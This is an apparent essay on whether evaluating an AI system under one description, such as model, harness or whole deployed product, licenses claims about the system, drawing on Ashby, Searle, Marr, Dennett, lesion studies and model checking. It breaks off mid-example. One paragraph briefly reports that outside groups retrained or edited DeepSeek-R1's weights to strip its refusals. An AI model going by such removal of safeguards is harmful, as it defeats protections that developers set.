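# Whether Evaluating an AI System Under One Description Licenses Claims About the Whole System

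## What counts as the system, and what a description leaves out

Every evaluation of an AI system relies on some description of that system. One team measures how well a language model predicts text, another studies the text it writes, and a third tests the finished product with its tools and safety filters switched on. Each team has a partial description, which names some of the system's variables, parts or behaviours and leaves out the rest. People often take a finding about the system as described and assert it of the whole system. This step, called transfer here, is sometimes sound, but the finding alone is rarely enough to tell whether it is.

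An engineer can describe the chat assistant on a shop's website as a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow. Someone watching it handle a complaint might call it a planner, since it looks up the order, checks the returns policy and then issues a refund. A lawyer reading a transcript sees a sequence of words. To the shop, it is a product with a supplier, a monthly bill, safeguards and customers. All of these descriptions can be true of the same assistant at once. The planner description is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what one means by planning, but the other descriptions don't by themselves rule it out.

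### One request, from training to reply

Suppose a customer types, "Can I still return the boots I bought in March?" The assistant's reply depends partly on training that ended months earlier. The assistant's core is a model, a trained network whose weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) stay the same while people use it. Its developers first trained it on a very large body of text. The training software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) be the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The software adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, called the cross-entropy. The value of −log p is 0.69 when the correct token had a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it had 0.01, so the penalty is largest where the network gave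 the correct token a very low probability.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation of how likely each continuation is, given the text so far. It is not a table of ready-made answers. A network at this stage continues text rather than answering customers, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which answers they prefer, and the training process turns those preferences into a reward and adjusts the weights to make higher-reward answers more likely.

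Lin stresses that both procedures alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skill. This makes the term "next-token predictor" ambiguous. After the first stage, the model's probabilities estimate what a writer would have put next. After the later stages, the model still returns a probability for each token, but these probabilities also reflect what raters rewarded, and the most probable text may be something nobody would have written.

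The customer's message to the shop goes first to the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its context and carries out its actions. The context is all the text the model receives: the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message, and perhaps a page from the returns policy found by a search. A filter may block the message if it looks abusive. Otherwise the model makes a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to next-token probabilities. The harness picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

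The way the harness picks each token affects whether the system's answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop allows returns within 60 days, the reply so far is "You can return them within", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "30", 0.3 to "60" and 0.1 to "14". A harness that always takes the most likely token will wrongly print 30 every time. With the same model and context, a harness that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will correctly print 60 in about three replies out of ten. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so T = 0.5 turns the three figures into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

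Lin distinguishes the learned distribution from the samples a system draws from it, and the boots example shows why an evaluator needs the distinction. An evaluator who asks once and gets the right answer learns little about the distribution. Even an evaluator who knew the distribution would also need to know the sampling setting to determine what customers see.

Instead of a reply, the model may output a line in a fixed format that the harness treats as an instruction to look up the customer's order. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Lin observes that a loop of this kind can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. The loop gives the first reason to describe the system as a planner, and it is why Lin also distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system. The deployed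 system is the model with everything around it in use: instructions, sampling method, tools, memory, safeguards and users. It can do things that are not apparent from the training objective. Lin reports that on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, retrieved documents raised GPT-4's accuracy by at least 32.6 per cent.

"Memory" can refer to several things. The model's weights store what it learned in training, in a lossy and biased form. Its context, which has a limited size, holds the input it is currently processing, including the customer's earlier messages. The shop may also keep customer profiles and logs in a database outside the model and paste parts of them into the context when they seem useful. Whether the assistant will remember a customer tomorrow depends on that database and the shop's rules for using it.

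Before the reply reaches the screen, another filter may check it. Such filters are easy to confuse with the effects of training. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Its official app has filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The model itself was also trained to refuse some questions. Independent groups have retrained or edited the weights and report versions that answer the same questions and largely keep their benchmark scores. Whether "R1" refuses to discuss Tiananmen therefore depends on whether the name refers to the app or to one of these altered versions. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot tell how much of a refusal comes from the model and how much from a filter.

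Evaluators now distinguish between models and systems. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines model evaluation and system evaluation separately, and counts guardrails, access to tools and interactions with users among the things that change what a system can do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls the model the core engine and the system the complete product, and lists failures that only the product can have. For example, a shop's assistant can invent a refund policy, refund the wrong order, or tell a customer that it has sent money when it has not.

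Lin pairs the last distinction, between competence at tasks and agency, with the claim that current systems have no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness. That claim is a contested philosophical position, whereas the other distinctions describe how engineers build these products, and one can accept them without taking a view on machine minds.

### The system as a list of variables

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought that people deciding which parts make up "the system" usually go wrong by pointing at an object. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he supposes that an experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side, lets it go and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30, 10 and then −24, on the far side. To check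 that 10 leads to −24, the experimenter holds the pendulum at 10 degrees and releases it. A quarter of a second later it stands at 3, not −24.

The same state has led to two different successors, so no prediction from the angle alone can be right both times. In the first run the pendulum was already moving when it passed 10 degrees; in the second it started from rest. Adding the bob's mass to the record does not help, but adding the angular velocity does, because each combination of angle and velocity has exactly one successor.

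Ashby concludes that a system, for the purposes of science, is "a list of variables". A pendulum has endless properties, including its temperature, its crystal structure, and the moisture and bacteria on it, and nobody has ever studied them all. Experimenters choose variables that suit their question and revise the list until they can predict the system's behaviour. But Ashby holds that only certain sets of facts will yield a single-valued rule, and finding them can be a major discovery. For example, the behaviour of rats on experimental diets made no sense until Gowland Hopkins identified vitamins. Other writers hold that a system's unity belongs to the thing itself. The reference site Principia Cybernetica Web sets Ashby's later phrase, "a set of variables selected by an observer", beside Iberall's definition of a system as a set of entities so connected that they form a whole. Ashby's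 version is more useful for deciding what to measure, because we can test a list of variables by checking whether it yields a single-valued rule.

For the shop's assistant, a list that contains only the customer's question fails the test, because the same question gets different replies on different days. Adding the instructions, the earlier conversation and the retrieved documents helps, but with random sampling the reply still varies. Ashby points out that although the next colour on a roulette wheel is unpredictable, the probability of red is steady at about a half, so a scientist can use the probability as the variable instead of the colour. Lin's distinction between distribution and sample is the same idea applied to language models. A given model and context fix the next-token probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but not the word that is printed.

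The pendulum's length was not on the list of variables because it never changed. Ashby calls such a quantity a parameter. It determines which rule the variables follow, so a table of readings for a 40-centimetre pendulum is wrong for a longer one. A shop's standing instructions, the temperature and the set of tools are also parameters. An evaluator who holds them constant gets results for one setting, which may be all she needs. A parameter can be present and make no difference, as one of Ashby's exercises asks the student to show. Anyone who objects that an evaluation left something out therefore needs a reason to think the missing item would have changed the answer to the question at hand.

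### One event under several descriptions

Ashby's lists differ in what they include, but philosophers of action noticed a separate difficulty that arises even when two descriptions pick out the same event. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people inside. She asks whether there are as many actions as descriptions, and answers that the descriptions fall into an order, in which each gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. The man may also be casting an odd shadow on the rock behind him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts, and that description may be just as true without his intending it.

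A person can know what he is doing under one description but not under another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a university teaching page, reproduces Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but does not know that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

In Donald Davidson's better-known example, from *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one act with four descriptions. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light but not, in the same sense, why he alerted the prowler, although both were the same event. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson holds that an event is intentional under a description only if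 the agent's reasons explain it under that description.

Many other properties do not depend on the wording. If he flipped the switch at nine o'clock, he alerted the prowler at nine o'clock. So before carrying a claim from one description to another, one has to ask whether the property it concerns depends on the wording.

In the boots example, the assistant prints "30 days" when the shop allows 60. That may be an excellent guess at what shops generally put on their websites, but it is false as a statement of this shop's policy. Whether the output is accurate therefore depends on the description, while the two seconds it took to appear do not. Explanations also depend on the description. An engineer asked why the token was "30" can point to the weights and the context, but a shop manager who asks why the assistant misinformed a customer wants to hear that the search failed to bring up the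 policy page. Both explanations are correct, though the manager could do very little with the engineer's.

An action's consequences also add descriptions of it. Flipping the switch counts as alerting the prowler only because there was a prowler, a pattern philosophers call the accordion effect. Similarly, a string of tokens counts as issuing a refund only where a harness carries it out, so the same string is just text in a laboratory test with no payment system attached.

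Anscombe and Davidson wrote about people, but their idea that a claim can hold of a thing under one true description and fail under another also applies to machines. Applying it does not require machines to have intentions, or Anscombe and Davidson to be right that the man at the switch performs a single act. Alvin Goldman held that flipping the switch and turning on the light are distinct actions, and the University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* summarises his rival view. If he is right, an evaluator who moves between descriptions is moving between different items, and she needs a reason for the move at least as much as on Anscombe and Davidson's view.

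### The inference in three lines

Much of what people say about AI systems, admiring or dismissive, has the same skeleton:

1. The system is D.
2. Things that are D have property P (or lack it).
3. So the system has P (or lacks it).

D might be "a next-word predictor" or "a model that scored well on a medical exam", and P might be the ability to plan, or safety in a clinic. If everything that is D has P, and the system is D, then the system has P, whatever else it may be. Read strictly, this form is valid, so the problem is in the premises.

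The description D may be false. For example, people sometimes argue that whatever a language model writes must be somebody else's, because the model is a store of copied text and such a store can return only what someone put into it. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones. But Lin reports that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources, so the argument fails because "a store of copied text" is wrong as a general account of a language model.

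More often D is true but incomplete, and the error is in the second line. Someone studies cases that are D and nothing more, finds that they lack P, and then writes "things that are D lack P" as though this also covered cases that are D and much else. The shop's assistant contains a model with fixed weights, and such a model on its own keeps no record of a conversation that has left its context. But the assistant may still remember the customer tomorrow, because the shop's database may hold the exchange and put it back into the context. Some philosophers call a common form of this error the "redescription fallacy", in which someone cites a humble, low-level description of a system to deny that it has some ability.

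Favourable findings about a model may also fail to hold for the system built around it. Xia and colleagues point out that a model that recognises objects well enough for parking does not make a self-driving car safe, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that a model with strong leaderboard scores may still fail once a company has added its own data, guardrails and retrieval.

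An incomplete description can also support a sound conclusion. Because the weights stay fixed in use, nothing the customer types today will alter them today. This argument leaves out the database, the filters and the shop's instructions, but they don't affect the conclusion because none of them writes to the weights. (If the company later trains on its logs, the premise that the weights stay fixed will no longer be true.) The same description failed to support the earlier conclusion about the customer's history, and the only difference here is P.

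Other arguments depend on a second premise that nobody has established. A popular one holds that language models learn the statistics of the internet, that whatever learns the statistics of a body of text can produce only its average, and that language models can therefore produce only bland text. But a model learns a whole distribution over continuations, including rare ones, and Lin attributes the flat tone of most assistants to choices such as a low temperature and training that favours generic phrasing. The conclusion can still be partly right about a given product. Lin also cites research in which stories that people wrote with a model's help were more similar to one another, even though readers judged them individually more creative. That is evidence about particular ways of using a model, and further tests with other prompts and sampling settings would be needed to show what such models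 must do.

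## Philosophical arguments about parts, levels and whole systems

### The man and the room

The best-known argument about whether a computer could understand language draws a conclusion about a whole system from one of its parts. Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he leaves angrily without paying, the program could report that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't say so. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI held that a computer running the right program literally understands such stories.

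Searle imagines running the program himself. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room while people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Since he has everything the program could give a computer, he concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

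According to the systems reply, an objection Searle heard at Berkeley, the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper and stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that the memorised program forms a second mind inside the man, because the only reason to believe in this mind is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody credits it with understanding.

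Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, agrees with Searle that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove. But he objects that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is about the man and the conclusion is about the system. Similarly, a firm may have sold pyjamas to Korea even though its cleaner never has. Copeland doesn't claim that the room understands Chinese, and he thinks that Schank's program understood nothing.

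The memorised version of Searle's argument becomes valid only with the extra premise that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland offers a counterexample to this premise in which researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small patch of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The patch proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of past and future, and the proofs appear on a screen in front of him. They mean nothing to him, so a part of him can do something that he can't. If Searle replied that the man can now prove theorems whatever he says about it, then the man who memorised the program could likewise understand Chinese despite denying that he does.

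A defender of Searle might accept all this for proving theorems but hold that understanding is different. That may be so, but the defender would have to show that no part of a person could understand something the person doesn't, which is close to what the thought experiment was supposed to establish.

Searle later adapted the argument to neural networks, which include today's language models. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each playing the part of one unit in a network. Copeland objects that, as in the original argument, what is true of the players may not be true of the whole. He also objects that the gym only simulates a network, and Searle insists that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. If a simulation can lack what the real thing has, we can conclude little about the network from a gym that understands nothing.

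None of this shows that any machine understands. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recall a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now usually called Blockhead. A large team has written in advance a good reply to anything a judge could ask, and the machine looks the replies up. Its conversation is as good as a person's, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent. A transcript is therefore also a partial description, because it leaves out how the system produced the words. But there are several ways to describe what goes on inside a system, and they can't all be used to answer the same questions.

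### Levels of one system

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the standard account of these levels of description in his book *Vision* (1982). He used a cash register as one example. The level he calls computational theory describes what the machine computes and why. The machine adds, and addition is the right operation partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which items are rung up. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the machine stores numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The level of implementation describes what physically carries out the procedure, which might be toothed wheels or a chip.

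A description at one of these levels constrains the others only loosely. Two cash registers can compute the same sums by different procedures, and the same procedure can run on wheels or on silicon. "Next-token predictor" belongs mostly to Marr's top level, since it describes the network's output and how the first round of training scored it. It doesn't specify the procedure the weights implement. Researchers need experiments to find out whether that procedure prepares for words further ahead, because that is a question about the algorithm.

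Daniel Dennett sorted descriptions by how people use them to predict behavior. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move (the intentional stance). The intentional stance takes by far the least effort, but critics complained that it might be only a convenient fiction.

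Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a point-by-point record. For a page of printed stripes with a few misprints, giving the rule for the stripes and listing the misprints takes far less space than recording every dot. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. There are no objects or movement in these rules, but a certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders instead of individual cells can predict a large grid quickly, but the prediction may be wrong if stray cells get in the way.

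In the Game of Life, gliders move across the grid even though no cell ever moves. These claims are consistent because "moves" applies to different things in each. Christian List developed this kind of observation into a formal theory in *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological* (2019). Each level has its own set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, specified using only the distinctions available at that level. A function σ: Ω₁ → Ω₂ maps each world at a finer level to exactly one world at a coarser level, so nothing can differ at the coarser level without some difference at the finer one. Many finer-level worlds may map to the same coarser-level world, just as many arrangements of voltages can represent the same chess position. Levels need not form a single ordering from fine to coarse, because two descriptions can each include distinctions that the other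 omits.

On this account, some claims have no truth value until one specifies a level. List had argued in an earlier paper on free will that claims about determinism are among them. Ashby's pendulum, for example, is deterministic when described by angle and velocity but not when described by angle alone. Whether the shop's assistant behaves randomly also depends on the description. The harness draws each token using a random-number generator, a program that starts from a stored number called a seed. The next token is in effect fixed if the description includes the seed, but only the probabilities are fixed if it leaves the seed out.

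List's function also shows that a complete low-level description settles what a system can do, but a partial one may not. People sometimes miss this distinction when they argue that a low-level description must settle what a system can do because everything the system does depends on its low-level workings. Given every weight, the full context and the sampling settings, the rest of the text follows. But "it predicts the next token" is a one-line summary that is equally true of a network that writes sonnets and one that writes gibberish, so it cannot settle which of the two we have.

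### How a point of view fixes the parts

Searle's critics, in accusing him of examining the wrong part, treated the parts as given in advance. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argued that the parts depend on what we take the system to be doing. In *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for Them* (1971), he describes how biologists begin with a view of what an organism is doing and then look for parts and processes that would together produce that activity. A different view leads to different parts, which may not match the first set. Someone who studies the heart as a pump will divide it into chambers, valves and muscle. The heart also releases a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure, and someone who studies it as a gland will pick out hormone-secreting cells scattered through tissue that the first description simply calls muscle.

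*Complexity and Organization*, a 1972 conference paper by the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, compares ways of dividing a piece of granite and a fruit fly into parts. Whether the granite is divided by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, the boundaries fall in nearly the same places. When the fly is divided by organs, cell types and biochemical reactions, the boundaries cut across one another. Wimsatt calls a system like the fly descriptively complex. He adds a separate measure, interactional complexity, for how much of a system's causal interaction crosses the boundaries of a given division. When much of it does, studying the parts one at a time gives poor predictions of the whole.

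AI products look more like the fly. An engineer who opens up the shop's assistant finds a network, a search tool, a database and some filters, and inside the network, layers of numbers. A regulator interested in how the assistant refuses dangerous requests needs to divide it differently. Some of the refusing comes from training that is spread through the weights, some from a sentence in the standing instructions and some from a filter, so no single item on the engineer's list does all of it. If she takes the filter out and the assistant still refuses a request, she has learned only that the filter wasn't needed for that request. The filter might still stop another request that gets past the model.

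### A chip studied like a brain

It is hard to check whether a method finds the right parts of a brain, because nobody knows what they are. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a device that people already understood completely. The device was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and, in a close variant, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuit, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

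One of their experiments copied the lesion study, in which researchers learn what a brain region does from what an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. Some transistors were needed for only one game, and a researcher who found the same thing in a brain might well conclude that she had located the part responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

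No transistor on the chip is dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. The transistors make up adders, registers and other simple circuits that every program uses. If only *Donkey Kong* needs a certain transistor, its failure probably corrupts an operation that the other two games don't use while starting up, and a fourth game might well need it. Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Jonas and Kording looked for "tuning", which neuroscientists find in cells that respond to a certain kind of stimulus. They found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, although these transistors were not brightness detectors.

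The measurements were accurate. The chip won't start *Donkey Kong* without that transistor, and someone repairing the chip would find that useful. The error is to infer that the transistor's function is to run the game because the game won't start without it. Kauffman's account explains why this inference is tempting, because a researcher who sees the chip as something that plays three games will look for parts that correspond to games. If the researcher instead sees it as a machine that executes instructions, the chip divides into parts that explain all three games.

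Brains differ from chips in many ways. A brain usually survives the loss of a single neuron, for example, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were individually indispensable. The study therefore shows that lesion experiments can produce clean, repeatable and misleading results even with perfect data, but not that lesion experiments on brains reach false conclusions. Researchers who switch off components of a language model to see which ability disappears are using the same method, and they need further evidence before they name a component after the ability that vanished.

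### "Just" a text predictor

The microprocessor study shows people reading too much into a low-level finding. Sceptics about AI often make the opposite mistake and use a low-level description, usually something like matrix multiplication or next-token prediction, to rule out a capacity. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it consists of hammers hitting strings, and brains couldn't think because they consist of firing neurons.

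The argument becomes valid with the added premise that nothing working in the way described could have the capacity. This premise is sometimes easy to support. For example, a list of a pocket calculator's components can show that it has no clock or outside connection, and so can't know today's date. In the dispute over whether language models understand, this premise is the point of disagreement, and the description of how the models work doesn't establish it.

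In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) find the same gap in journalism and popular commentary. They quote several writers who call chatbots "autocomplete on steroids" or something similar. They accept that this description may be accurate, but object to the claim that chatbots are "just" that. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a Van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but not only that.

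They also consider a more careful sceptic who adds that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They object that nobody has produced such an explanation, and they argue that the claim fails to support the sceptic's conclusion either way. If "everything the system does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system understands. If it excludes them, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the system doesn't understand.

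The dilemma seems to miss an option. A sceptic could describe the evidence in words that both sides accept, such as which strings the system prints and which errors it makes, and then ask whether understanding is needed to explain it. Dennett's gliders provide a better objection to this sceptic. The rule for single cells explains everything that happens on the grid, yet the grid still contains gliders. Even a complete low-level explanation leaves open whether a higher-level description is also true. The sceptic therefore needs to show that text prediction excludes understanding, not just that it explains the output.

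*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways in which sceptics try to improve on the "just autocomplete" argument. One, which the paper calls the robustness strategy, starts from a model's failures. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on any task for which that ability is enough, so when it fails such a task, we should be less confident that it has the ability. This is a far better argument than "just autocomplete" because its conclusion is a matter of degree. Similarly, if a pupil does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor is right to suspect that she has memorised the answers.

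But a failure can have other causes. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake reflects a limit on its input more than an inability to count. People also make systematic mistakes without anyone concluding that they can't think. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake.

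Their other target, the etiological strategy, offers a different causal explanation of the behaviour. If the shop's assistant writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" because raters preferred polite replies, the phrase is weak evidence of sympathy. But this origin doesn't show that sympathy is absent, since a child may learn to say sorry long before meaning it. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that both strategies are powerful challenges to generous views of machine minds, but that neither is conclusive. In their view, everyday practice gives some reason to credit language models with states such as beliefs, which can be understood without heavy metaphysical commitments, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It gives much less reason to credit them with conscious experience.

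Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, which means assuming that a language model is looking up stored answers until evidence rules this out. Language models memorise a great deal, so a correct answer to an exam question that appeared in the training data is poor evidence of anything but memory. Tests on new problems and studies of what happens inside the network can make the lookup explanation more or less believable. They think language models blend patterns flexibly enough to count as more than Blockheads.

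### An argument that supplies the missing premise

Some sceptics argue for the premise that the redescription fallacy leaves out, including Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data contain the expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate.

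Bender and Koller illustrate the claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, who has never seen anything on land, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail. They also argue that a system trained only on the text of computer programs, without ever seeing one run, has no way to learn what the programs output.

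The piano example does not refute this argument, because the argument gives a reason why things that fit the description should lack the property. Its weak points are the description and the test. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn from form alone, but many current models have also learned from images, human judgements of their answers, and the results of running code. Each of these sources provides some information about what linguistic form relates to, though how much is open to debate.

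Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by asking it for help with a bear, and its replies were useless. Today's assistants give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that a system with this kind of training would break down in conversation. It doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since someone can still hold that the system gives good advice without knowing what a bear is. But they can no longer cite the failed replies as evidence, and have to rely on the definition of meaning.

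### From a computation to a physical thing

The arguments so far concern people who use a humble description of a system to deny that it has a mind. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that computational functionalists, on the other side of the debate, mistake a description of a physical process for the process itself. Computational functionalism is the view that conscious experience depends only on the pattern of cause and effect in a system and could therefore arise in silicon as well as in a brain.

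Lerchner's argument starts from the usual definition of a physical system running a computation. The system passes from a physical state p to a physical state p′ according to the laws of physics. The computation passes from an abstract state A to an abstract state A′ according to its rules. The system runs the computation if there is a mapping f such that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. Lerchner argues that someone has to supply f. Physics determines a transistor's voltage, but someone has to decide that this voltage counts as a 1. He calls whoever does this the mapmaker, and argues that only a creature that already has experiences can be one. If so, consciousness has to come before computation and can't be a product of it.

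A single logic gate shows that what a system computes depends partly on f. One kind of gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if high stands for 1 and OR if high stands for 0, although its wiring and behaviour are the same in both cases. Lerchner makes the point with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages, which could stand for a tune, the tune played backwards or a run of share prices.

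Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against functionalism in 1988. He argued that with enough freedom in choosing the mapping f, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that f must also correctly describe what the system would have done in states it never entered. This requirement rules out most contrived mappings, but it still allows the gate to be read as OR. However, changing the labels doesn't change the gate's pattern of cause and effect, and a functionalist can say that experience depends on that pattern.

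In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) answer on Lerchner's behalf that even if we drop the labels, someone still has to choose which physical differences matter and where the system ends. They add that two physically different machines running the same computation can share only an abstract type, so a mapmaker is still needed. But the same could be said about pumps. A heart and a mechanical replacement also share only an abstract type, and someone had to decide what counts as pumping, but the replacement really does move blood.

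Lerchner himself uses the mechanical heart to show what a functional description leaves out. The device pumps blood but releases no hormones, and patients who have one may suffer as a result. He also notes that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. Both examples are sound, and together they suggest that whether reproducing the right organisation is enough depends on the property. It is enough for pumping blood and adding numbers, but not for making glucose. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that brains add using biological machinery and calculators add without it. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like addition or more like glucose, and these examples can't settle that question.

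Klatzmann and Doerig doubt that any experiment could decide the question either, if the substrate matters for more than the information processing it allows. They imagine a patient who has some brain tissue that is crucial for consciousness replaced with a chip. The chip processes information exactly as the tissue did, so the patient behaves as before and still insists that she is conscious. Someone who thinks the material itself matters may say that her experience has gone or changed, but nothing she reports could count for or against this. Klatzmann and Doerig are arguing against the view that only biological systems can be conscious. Lerchner doesn't hold that view, since he allows that a synthetic system with the right physical make-up might be conscious. But he does hold that replacing neurons with chips that copy only their electrical signals would remove the experience, so the difficulty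 applies to him too. He would reply that he is offering a proof from the nature of computation, which needs no experiment, but that proof still depends on its premises.

The redescription fallacy is denying that a system has a high-level property because of a low-level description, such as concluding that it doesn't understand because it multiplies matrices. Someone commits the abstraction fallacy by inferring a claim about the physical system from a high-level description, such as concluding that it is in pain because it runs the same computation as a brain in pain. Both charges of fallacy can be right, because each is only that a conclusion doesn't follow from a description. Someone who accepts both will hold that describing the shop's assistant as a "next-token predictor" doesn't show that it understands nothing, and that describing it as computing what a person computes wouldn't show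 that it feels anything.

Lerchner also makes the stronger claim that no computation could ever produce experience. In support, he argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because anything hurts. That is true, but a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, and people still feel pain. Lerchner explains the difference by saying that experience is part of the physical make-up of a living brain but not of a chip. He may be right, but the facts about voltages don't establish that, and an argument that relied on them alone would be an instance of the redescription fallacy.

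## When a result about a simplified model holds of the real system

Philosophers have mostly argued about one description at a time, but computer scientists needed general rules because they check chips and programs far too large to examine state by state. They instead study a simplified model, meaning a small diagram or set of equations rather than a trained network, and ask whether their findings hold for the original system. Their theorems show that the answer depends on the kind of claim. For example, a simplified model can be enough to prove that a system never does one thing, yet be poor evidence that it can do another.

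### "It never does X" and "it can do X"

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out a general theory of such simplifications, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. Suppose a programmer wants to be sure that a program never divides by zero. She can't try every input, but she can run the program on coarse values that record only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. A positive number times a positive number is always positive, so the analysis records only that result. A positive number plus a negative one could be any of the three, so the analysis has to keep all three possibilities. The coarse run therefore covers everything the program can do, and perhaps some things it can't. A simplified model with this property is called an over-approximation.

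Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, built over-approximations for model checking, in which software searches all the states a design can reach. A function h assigns each real state to an abstract state, which several real states may share. The simplified diagram has an arrow from a to b whenever the system can move from at least one real state s with h(s) = a to a real state t with h(t) = b. With simplifications of this kind, they could check an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

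In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If h merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the step from red to green becomes an arrow from red to go. The step from green to yellow becomes an arrow from go to itself, and the step from yellow to red becomes an arrow from go to red.

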